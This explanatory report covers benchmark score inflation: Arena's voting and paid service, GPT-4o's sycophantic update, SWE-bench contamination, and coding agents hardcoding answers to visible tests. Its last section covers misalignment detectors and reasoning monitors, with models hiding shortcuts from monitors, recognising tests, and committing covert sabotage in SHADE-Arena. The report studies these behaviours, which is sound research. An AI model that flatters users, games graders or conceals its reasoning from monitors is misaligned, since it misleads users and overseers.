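log-odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ · (style of i's answer − style of j's answer)

Here γ is the estimated effect of style on votes, with a separate value for each feature. If voters usually favour longer answers, the calculation attributes part of a verbose model's wins to length and lowers the model's estimated strength. This reduces score inflation only from features that Arena measures, which do not include a flattering tone or unjustified confidence. It may also remove credit for real quality, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful.

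### When user approval taught ChatGPT to flatter

OpenAI had a related problem in the same month, though it did not involve Arena. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

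OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

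OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

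The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded. Using one model judge for both training and testing creates the same problem. The experts' impressions were more independent evidence because the experts had not supplied that reward.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report separate tests of each change, so how much of the flattery came from the buttons is unknown. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Arena's voters also judge an answer soon after reading it. They can correctly pick the clearer or more pleasant answer and still miss that its advice is bad, which might become obvious only weeks later. Comparing two answers side by side may help them notice empty praise, but the GPT-4o episode does not test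 this.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

Arena now earns its money by selling detailed versions of this feedback. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for model developers and other businesses. Arena said the service would provide analyses based on its community's votes and representative samples of the feedback, and would help customers improve their models.

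Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. This figure projects current sales over a full year, and Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In January, its valuation had been $1.7 billion and its annualised revenue $30 million. Arena announced the funding together with a new Alignment Index, which covers unwanted behaviour in real use.

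In the funding announcement quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena presents its commercial role as a solution to the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks, which it argues fail once models recognise that they are being tested. It says the world needs a neutral third party to examine AI in actual use. There is a good case for this, since Arena's visitors bring their own questions and can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. New votes also let Arena measure a model again after its developer has stopped choosing between variants.

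Arena does not regard training models to suit its voters' preferences as a problem in itself. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing and data help models satisfy the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the aim is a chatbot that Arena's visitors enjoy using, but less convincing for a law firm choosing a model, because its staff may need more accuracy than an Arena voter can check.

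The paid service is a concern because it sells the companies Arena ranks information about how to do better. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by a market research firm, compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, because Arena sells users' combined preferences back to the developers. Customers that buy more feedback could fit their models more closely to Arena's voters, and rivals that cannot afford it would fall behind in the ranking even if their models were equally useful elsewhere. Arena also depends on the goodwill of large customers whose models it may have to rank low or remove.

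None of this is evidence that Arena favours paying customers. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work, and its business would suffer if developers stopped trusting the results. Singh and colleagues finished their study before the paid service existed, so they could not measure its effect. Researchers could do so by comparing how much customers' models improve on Arena with how much they improve in blind comparisons elsewhere, using voters and prompts that Arena had never supplied to developers.

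## Coding benchmarks that became reinforcement-learning tasks

Code is easier to grade than conversation because a computer can run it. A coding benchmark gives a model a software project and a request, then tests the code the model writes. The result doesn't depend on a voter's taste, so it is also a convenient reward for reinforcement learning. Developers can now train on thousands of tasks built like the benchmarks they report scores on, and some of the benchmarks' answers have entered the training data too.

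### How a bug report becomes a reward

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the tasks work. Each comes from an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It has these parts:

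- the repository, meaning the project's code as it stood before the fix
- the text of the issue
- tests that fail until someone resolves the issue
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else

The model receives the code and the issue but not the tests. It edits the code, a program runs the tests, and the task counts as solved only if they all pass.

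A developer can train a model on a coding benchmark task with almost the same setup used for evaluation. The model attempts the task several times, and the test results serve as the rewards. Nobody has to write a reference solution or read the code.

Some benchmarks now come with everything needed to run them. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a benchmark of longer tasks, packages each task with instructions, a software environment and a program that checks the result, and one command runs the whole set. To train on it, a developer would only need to use the results to update the model.

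Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends training models on tasks where they must rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they cannot read. Each task has many small tests, so the reward can be the share that pass. This helps with hard tasks, where every attempt may fail overall but some pass more tests than others.

### SWE-bench Verified from release to withdrawal

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each task. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024.

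GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. In June 2025, Brand and Denain reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and that half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. They concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects, but not that it could do software engineering in general.

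The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models that had seen the answers as the reasons.

For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

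| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The audit covered only difficult tasks, so its error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, which is still more than the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

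One of these tasks shows why faulty tests also matter in training. Its hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. When the task is used for evaluation, a model that fixes the fault but chooses another name fails unfairly. In reinforcement learning, only attempts that happen to use that name earn a reward, so a model that trains on the task often enough can learn the name, just as it can learn a grader's preference for long answers.

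### Fixes that models recalled from memory

OpenAI first noticed signs of exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that was not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. A Django expert might know that too, but the task was supposed to test whether the model could work from the issue.

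OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced the new condition in a Django login function exactly, but put it several lines too early.

GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The published examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each could recall or how much their scores would fall without those tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. These findings support its decision to stop using the benchmark, but they do not establish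 its broader claim that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive for doing so, since leaked answers can make rivals' models look better. However, OpenAI's own model also recalled answers.

Ordinary pretraining can expose a model to SWE-bench answers even if no one deliberately trains on the benchmark. The 12 projects it draws on are public, and a recent copy of a project normally contains both the fixes and the tests.

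### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI's search found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix exactly. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

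These figures are hard to explain by a rise in ability alone. Human reviewers counted 34.1% of the tasks as broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem they chose most often was that the tests were too lenient, which would let models pass with incomplete work. If the other broken tasks were impossible, even a perfect programmer would score only about 75%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions the reviewers considered unfair. They may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or remembered them from training.

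Developers knew about the problem before the audit. Ganhotra quotes a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, known leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the overall results of its second audit but not the labels for individual tasks, so other researchers cannot simply remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

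### Training sets built on the same plan

Researchers also built training sets that follow SWE-bench's design. SWE-Gym, released in late 2024, contains 2,438 Python tasks, each with a repository, a written request and runnable tests. The SWE-Gym paper reports that training open models on successful attempts at these tasks raised their scores by up to 19 percentage points on two versions of SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Verified.

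The SWE-bench team announced its own training set, SWE-smith, on the benchmark's website in May 2025, inviting readers to train new models for software engineering. SWE-smith creates each task by damaging working code until some of its existing tests fail, and the model must then repair the code. This method needs no real bug reports and produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on successful attempts at such tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

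Both training sets drew their tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench's original 12, so this is benchmark-targeted training rather than test leakage. The models evidently learned something useful for unfamiliar projects, but the training tasks and the test shared a programming language, format and grading method. The gains are therefore good evidence that the models can repair Python code under those conditions, but weak evidence that they can design new software or work in another language.

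### Familiar tasks with small changes

The company Datacurve designed DeepSWE to avoid both leaked answers and unfair tests. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, its 113 tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. It also wrote the tests by hand to check what a program does rather than how it is written. Datacurve says that DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

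Original tasks lose some of this protection once they are public. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change, for example, requires file names in lowercase. As *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes, many agents (models that work through a task with software tools) did much worse on the altered tasks. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models:

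| Result | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original DeepSWE tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on the altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks could simply be harder. Suppose each altered task requires all the original work plus one new detail, and a model that could solve the original misses that detail 18% of the time. The scores would fall to 62.2% and 68.7%, very close to the observed figures, even if neither model had ever seen DeepSWE.

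This explanation is less convincing when the change is as simple as using lowercase. A good agent should rarely miss that, unless training has made it follow the old version. If the attempts show that agents often write the original file names after reading the new instructions, memory is a likely cause. If they fail elsewhere, the changes may have made the work harder in some less obvious way.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports results from a deliberately harder edition of a coding benchmark. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the earlier version lost between 9.1 and 26.1 points, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The unequal drops could mean that some models had fitted the old benchmark more closely, but harder tasks can also expose differences in ability that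 easier ones hide.

A better control would be a model that could not have trained on DeepSWE or tasks derived from it. Its drop in score would estimate how much harder the changes make the tasks, and any larger drop in an exposed model would suggest score inflation. Thankaraj and colleagues' Inflation Score uses the same subtraction. The replication cannot make this comparison, because nobody outside the companies knows whether either model was exposed. The two models' drops also differ by only 2.5 points. With four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, that difference has a standard error of about six points, if all the attempts are independent.

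Benchmark makers could test whether exposure raises scores by writing two versions of every task at the same time and publishing one at random. The public and private versions would then be equally hard on average, so if later models did better on the public ones, exposure would be the likely reason.

### Grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests

Stronger evidence of exposure comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on work they carry out by typing commands. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, referred to hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old one,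 which extra difficulty would not explain.

Qin and colleagues repeated this study too. In one setting the models solved the tasks normally. In the other, the researchers started the model's reasoning for it so that it would list its instructions. A model judge then looked for hidden rules that the model could not have read in the task. The table shows the number of tasks with at least one such rule:

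| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

In a task about writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact pitch ranges that the hidden tests allow for the four voices, although the instructions give no ranges. In a task about radioactivity in food, it considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it. It then left the correction out, citing a nonexistent instruction, and its answer passed the hidden test.

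Some of the matches may be good guesses, so Qin and colleagues call them "candidates". Music textbooks give standard ranges for voices, for instance, and a model judge can misclassify a sensible assumption as a recalled rule. But guessing would not easily explain why K3.1 Pro produced so many more matches than K3, or why it followed a rule that the edited task contradicted.

Franzen (2026) describes K3.1 Pro in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as a further trained version of K3. The two models share a base, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The additional rules therefore probably came from post-training.

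How they got there is unknown. Moonshot could have trained on the benchmark's tasks, perhaps without recognising them in data from a supplier. Repeated rewards can teach a model which choices pass even if it never reads the tests. Alternatively, the model may have trained on versions of the tasks that stated the rules in their instructions, which would explain why it treats the rules as instructions.

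The effect on K3.1 Pro's score is also uncertain. If it solved all nine tasks only because it used the hidden rules, those nine tasks would account for about 14 points of its score on the 63 tasks. The effect could be smaller if it would have solved some of them anyway, or larger if it used other hidden rules without mentioning them, because the judge would not have counted those.

Kimi K3 had already shown an unusual focus on graders. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 of its attempts at biology tasks and found references to the evaluation in about 61%, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Grok 4.5. In a separate set of tasks, K3 mentioned being evaluated slightly more often when the researchers had removed every sign of a test (29%) than when they had left the signs in (26%). In one task, it calculated 17.49 but considered reporting 17.45 to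 match the answer it thought the task's author expected.

LatchBio counted these references to graders by searching for keywords, and it notes that other models may consider the grader without mentioning it. The study also doesn't show that coding rewards caused the behaviour. K3 recalled almost no hidden rules on Terminal-Bench, so frequent references to graders don't by themselves explain what K3.1 Pro recalled.

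### Code that passes only the tests it can see

A model can also fit its work to tests it has never seen in training, if it can run them while it works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests:

- Visible tests check features one at a time. The agent can run them as often as it likes.
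- Held-out tests combine the same features in realistic ways. The agent never sees them, but the specification covers everything they require.

For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group results. A held-out test would do both in one query. The measure is simple:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

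Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished the agents. The gaps varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they averaged about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

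One agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. If a developer used those visible tests as a reward, this program would receive the maximum reward, and training would make such programs more common.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it may be ordinary failure. If each feature works in 95% of realistic uses, failures are independent, and a held-out test needs five features, the program passes only 77% of such tests even if the agent never tried to cheat. The gap still shows that the visible score overestimates how well the finished program works. Measuring how often an agent exploits the tests requires reading its code.

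Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues used MMLU to measure general ability, though it is only a rough guide and developers can also train towards it. The result still suggests that more capable models build sounder programs, even though they had just as much opportunity to fit the visible tests.

### Why training on realistic tasks can still be worthwhile

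Developers can reasonably defend training on tasks like these. People want models that fix software, and practice at fixing software should help, even if a benchmark inspired the exercises. It would be odd to forbid developers from training models on work their customers need just because a test includes the same work.

The evidence partly supports this view. In the MaxxBench replication, both models kept a little over 80% of their original scores after the changes. They could not have passed the altered tasks just by repeating old solutions, because those no longer met the requirements. Training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith also improved performance on projects outside their training sets.

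Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) provides a more demanding check by testing agents on ten tasks from companies' own software, which is not on the public internet. The tasks include work on billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best configuration, Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, solved 38.8%. It could not have done so by recalling public fixes, so the model has real skill at this work. But with only ten tasks, the exact percentage is uncertain, and the gap between it and public benchmark scores could come from harder tasks as well as inflated public scores.

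None of these results shows how much of a leading model's skill came from benchmark-like tasks. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, giving only one of them such tasks, and testing both on private code. The developers best able to run this experiment have little reason to publish the results.

The tests also omit some of what makes code good, such as how easy it is to maintain. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured part of this by giving agents series of three related tasks from 50 Python repositories. For each later task, the agent started once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

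Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. Part of the drop came from existing errors, since two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed earlier tests. A reward that covers only a single task doesn't penalize a model for leaving such problems for the next one. A developer could extend the reward to cover the later tasks, but each training attempt would then take longer and cost more.

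## Alignment tests and monitors used during training

Developers also test models for behavior such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or evading human supervision. A model is aligned if its goals and behavior match what its developers intend. Alignment tests put a model in invented situations to see whether it behaves badly, while monitors check its actions or written reasoning as it works.

Score inflation exaggerated a model's skills in the earlier cases, but on alignment tests and monitors it makes a model's faults look smaller than they are. A model can get a clean result because training removed the fault, or because training taught the model not to show it.

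### Rejecting a model or training against the detector

A developer with a test for misalignment can run it on the finished model and discard the model if it fails, or build the test into training and penalise the model for failing. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that only the second use ruins the test.

Suppose half of the models that a developer might train are misaligned, and the detector passes 10% of the misaligned models and 90% of the aligned ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 misaligned and 450 aligned ones pass, so a model that passes is 90% likely to be aligned. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains another until one passes, that model is still 90% likely to be aligned, provided the runs are independent. This is because each run draws from the same population, and no model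 has been trained to pass.

Now suppose the developer trains against the detector. This raises the pass rate to 95% for misaligned models and 100% for aligned ones, but half of the models are still misaligned. Of 1,000 models, 500 aligned and 475 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes now has only a 51% chance of being aligned. The failure rate drops from 50% to 2.5%, which would look like excellent progress to anyone who saw only the detector's results.

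MacDermott expects something like this because he assumes the test is easy to get around. A misaligned model needs only a small change in its parameters to pass, and training is likely to reach that change before the larger one that would make the model aligned. He compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. Those who can answer without warning mostly speak French, but if a poster announces the question and a prize of £1,000,000, anyone can look up the answer first.

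His own figures are more pessimistic. He supposes that 90% of models are misaligned. A model that passes the same detector then has a 50% chance of being aligned if the detector is used only to reject models, and probably about a 10% chance after training against it. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, rejection raises the chance to 2%. Keeping a weak detector out of training therefore preserves only a little information.

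### What developers learn from rejected models

When a model fails, developers look at what went wrong, change the data or the training method, and try again, rather than drawing another model at random. MacDermott concedes this, and also that developers usually want the best score they can get, not just a pass. He still expects far less overfitting than from training on the detector directly, because that has been the pattern in ordinary machine learning. ImageNet rankings survived years of reuse, which partly supports him. But the ImageNet researchers could check their results on new images with known labels, and nobody has a comparable supply of models known to be aligned.

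The detector becomes less useful if the changes happen to favour models whose faults it misses, even though no model has trained on its verdicts. In the example, if the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 30%, a passing model is 75% likely to be aligned.

Rejected runs may also have a common cause. One commenter on MacDermott's post thinks alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case many methods will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely, with 90% of models aligned in the first and 10% in the second, and the detector is as good as before. If the first model passes, it is 90% likely to be aligned. If one model fails and the next passes, the probability that the passing model is aligned drops to 74%, because the failure is evidence that alignment is hard. If three models fail before one passes, it drops to 52%.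 A developer who reports the final pass but not the failures therefore withholds evidence about the model.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the same point about repeated failures and also defends some training on the test. It uses Bayes' rule in this form:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

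Training against a detector usually brings the two pass rates closer together, which lowers the last term. But it may also make more models aligned, which raises the odds before the test. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, as these invented figures show:

| How the developer uses the detector | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
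|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rejects failures | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Changes the method after each rejection, without fixing faults | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Trains against the detector and only hides faults | 50% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Trains against the detector and fixes most faults | 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% |

The last two rows show very different outcomes, but the developer would have trouble telling them apart because the overall pass rates are 97.5% and 99.5%. To find out which had happened, the developer would need a second detector with different weaknesses.

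The reply suggests that the outcome may depend on when the penalty is applied. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good conduct, so a penalty could shape its values before they settle. The same penalty later, on a capable model, might only teach it to fake. The reply also points out that a company can't discard many training runs if each costs, say, $10 billion. It recommends using the test on cheaper trial runs to learn which training methods to abandon.

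All these calculations depend on the detector's pass rates, which are hard to measure. The same wrong answer can be deception from one model and an honest mistake from another, as *Misalignment classifiers* explains, so even a person who reads the whole record may not know how to label it.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa report that Google applied such a penalty by mistake in one training run. The penalty was for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, but it also covered the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts much less, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled.

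Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself:

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

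If the second figure means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words. A team that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model's conduct got worse.

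Google also examined a comparable run after making the reasoning no longer visible. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison does not establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because reinforcement learning can teach a model more shortcuts whenever they earn rewards.

Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut can fail to stop it from taking the shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and so earns 0.4 on average, while a shortcut always earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the model mentions it. Raising the penalty to 0.7 reduces the reward for a mentioned shortcut from 0.5 to 0.3, which is less than honest work earns, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns 1. The penalty can't remove the incentive to cheat unless it also applies to cheating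 that the model never mentions.

Earlier experiments had also found that a model penalised for stating its intention to cheat could keep cheating without stating it. Google cites its own case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The reasoning is worth protecting because it can give monitors a lot of information. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a review by Google DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) accept that written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. They argue that this happens mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that on hard tasks the model needs the text to get the answer right, so the text should contain useful evidence of what the model is doing.

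Test results for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) fit this argument. In SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage, the model has an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4 completed the side task undetected in 26% of attempts when it had a private place to reason and in 17% when it had none. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to.

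Later models may be better at controlling what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew that at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet. A model with enough control could keep anything a monitor would flag out of its reasoning, even if training had never penalized that reasoning.

### What Anthropic kept out of training

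Anthropic had applied some pressure to reasoning too. Its report says that the training of Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic discovered internal miscommunication about this only after METR, an independent evaluator, asked questions. It moved away from the practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though it had no strict policy against it. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the pressure changed the earlier models' reasoning.

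The report, which draws on the system card for Opus 4 (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), is unusually specific about the ways in which alignment tests had influenced training:

- Sabotage tests: Anthropic did not meaningfully track or use results from tests such as SHADE-Arena during training.
- Other alignment tests: the results influenced broad choices, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness.
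- Automated audits: Anthropic wrote a few dozen reinforcement-learning prompts with the same tool that it used to audit the model.
- Public test sets: most appeared after the cut-off date for Opus 4's training data, and all contained canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find a file and exclude it.

The prompts made with the audit tool are the most obvious overlap but probably matter least. Anthropic saw no appreciable change in the model's behaviour, even on the narrow subjects the prompts covered. The tool also generates new scenarios as it runs, and Anthropic added dozens of evaluations after writing the prompts.

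The influence on broad choices is harder to assess, because it resembles changing the method after each rejection. Anthropic audited earlier snapshots of Opus 4 as well as the final model, so it could see which problems remained and adjust. This feedback carries much less detail about a test than a reward does, and it may fix real faults. But it makes a clean final audit weaker evidence than the same result from a test that had no influence on training. The sabotage tests come closer to having had no influence, but they mainly measure whether a model can sabotage work secretly, not whether it wants to.

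Alignment research can also end up in training data through the web. Some early snapshots of Opus 4 adopted the character of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because they had trained on the study's published transcripts. In this case the exposure made the model look worse. Anthropic added measures that largely eliminated the behaviour.

Anthropic tested whether its methods could find hidden faults by using models in which researchers had planted some. The methods found them in both exercises it had run. Two successes are encouraging but too few to estimate the pass rates required for MacDermott's calculation, and faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

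### When a model recognises the test

Keeping a test out of training does not help if the model can recognise it as one. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will fail only 2% of them.

Training can encourage a model to lie only outside test-like situations. Such a model earns the same rewards on test-like training tasks as a model that never lies, so the rewards don't favor the honest one.

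Opus 4 showed clear written signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour in those cases. The true rate may be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Another result in the same report suggests that Opus 4 could often tell tests from real use. Researchers told the model to give a forbidden answer at least once, but never in response to a message that was being checked. The checked messages came from evaluations, and the rest came from real users. Across 5,000 messages, Opus 4 succeeded in 75.3% of trials without written reasoning, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7. The two kinds of message were easy to tell apart, so this is weak evidence about more realistic tests, but it shows that a model can reliably use such a difference when it has a reason to.

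Anthropic found warning signs in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which recognised evaluations more readily than earlier models. Its report's conclusions do not cover either model. Anthropic expects that near-future models may be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests.

Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it noticed a test, because it thought the test was about strategic skill. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* points out a related finding, that Gemini committed less sabotage when an automated investigator removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenarios. Some failures may therefore come from a model playing the role that the test seemed to suggest, and training against them would correct a fault that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

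Google has responded by building some tests from real situations that its models encountered in deployment. These give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but Shah and Farquhar doubt that they would catch a very competent schemer. Google's report on Argon also examines evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests of chemical and biological risk. A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge could make itself look safe by answering badly.

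### The case for training on known faults

Developers can't leave a known fault unfixed just to keep a test independent of training. In Anthropic's first checks on how Opus 4 treated users with delusions, the model usually challenged false beliefs with sympathy. A larger investigation after release found it less reliable in long conversations, where it would affirm the delusion if a simulated user kept insisting. Anthropic changed the model's standing instructions and trained newer models to behave better; leaving the fault alone would have put vulnerable people at risk.

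*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against proxies for good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, and sees current models' behaviour as a hopeful sign. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says detectors are useful partly because developers can use them to test remedies, or even train against them. It adds that this works better the more robust the detector is.

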